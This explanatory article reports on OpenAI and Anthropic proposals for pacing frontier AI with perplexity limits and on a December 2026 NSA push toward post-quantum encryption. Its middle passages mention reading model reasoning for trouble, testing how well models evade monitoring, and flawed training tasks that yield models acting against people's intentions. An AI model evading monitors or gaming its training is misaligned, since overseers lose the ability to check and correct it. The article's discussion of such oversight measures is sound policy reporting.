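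Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not exceed it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

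OpenAI's proposal has an indicator and an action, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it or what would happen if one did not. Amodei's plan gives public agencies or licensed testers the power to block a model.

Pachocki admits that developers use different test data, that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Companies can sometimes compare scores directly, however. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft tested one of its models on OpenAI's data, with permission, and got 0.819. The two companies split text into tokens in the same way, but many others do not.

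Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and welcomed shared measures, but argued that a limit based on perplexity has three drawbacks. The first is that such a limit misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, when the model practises tasks such as programming and gets rewards for success. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal index of general ability.

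| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index.

Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond to a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his argument that a developer could change its training to make perplexity look worse without making the model less capable. Developers might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

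Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than this exchange suggests, because Pachocki had already acknowledged the first problem and wanted other measurements as well. Kaplan would add tests of how capable finished models are in general, how well they evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Perplexity can be stated precisely, but nobody can say which score is dangerous. Kaplan's tests are closer to the dangers themselves, though they could bring back the ambiguity of Anthropic's first thresholds.

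### The encryption warning

In December 2026 governments and companies issued a warning that specified an action and who should take it. Banks, hospitals, messaging apps and governments protect data with public-key cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. Experts have long expected quantum computers to solve them eventually. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, replacements designed to resist quantum computers.

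On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new encryption methods. According to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI* (2026), the NSA called unspecified discoveries by AI companies "a significant threat". The same day, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA said jointly that AI did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography. Hindustan Times' *A quiet warning behind Big AI's sudden rush to upgrade internet encryption* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call to move as soon as possible, and that Britain's cybersecurity agency issued its own call.

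The two American statements are compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but people can easily quote one against the other. The public also can't judge the evidence. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that he had been briefed on "a big deal" and could not yet give the details. He has a commercial interest because his company provides internet security, but the government agencies do not.

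Two days before the advisory, Anthropic had also reported that AI-assisted research had lowered its long-term confidence in two of the new standards. It added that the result had no practical consequences for today's systems, and the NSA still recommends the new methods. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that experts also want organisations to build systems that let them replace any method quickly.

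There are reasons to start early even without the secret discoveries. A NIST cryptographer told The Korea Times that past changes of this kind took 10 to 15 years. Counting from 2024, this one would finish between 2034 and 2039, but some experts see a significant chance that a quantum computer able to break current encryption will arrive between 2029 and 2031. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for "Immediate" Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that, according to the NSA, attackers are already storing encrypted data to read later. A medical record that has to stay private for 20 years could therefore be at risk now.

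The Korea Times also reports a consultant's estimate that the move would cost 2.5% to 5% of one year's computing budget, spread over several years. If a successful attack would cost an organisation a full year's computing budget, and the move would prevent it, the cost-loss threshold is at most 5%. Organisations that will have to move anyway need only weigh the extra cost of moving sooner.

Much of the response began before the warning. Cloudflare says 73% of human traffic on its network already uses post-quantum encryption. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* reports that a White House order in June had given American agencies until 2035 to switch, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. Britain also wants large organisations to finish by 2035. Some equipment will take longer to fix than websites because its owners can't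 update the encryption and will have to replace the hardware.

The first reactions to the December warning were mixed. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase saw no immediate threat to Bitcoin from Anthropic's research, while several investors in the industry called for an urgent move. A columnist for TechCentral.ie, who considers most predictions of AI doom worthless, took this one seriously after the NSA and the companies spoke out.

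People who take a warning seriously may still not act on it. In *Digital security*, Gongora describes how his colleagues at De Montfort University offered organisations new encryption technology. The organisations accepted that the threat was real and that they had to act, then asked whether it could wait a few more years. If the repair succeeds, there will be little to see, as with the year 2000 problem. The NSA has asked operators to list and report their vulnerable systems, so officials will be able to count how many still need replacing.
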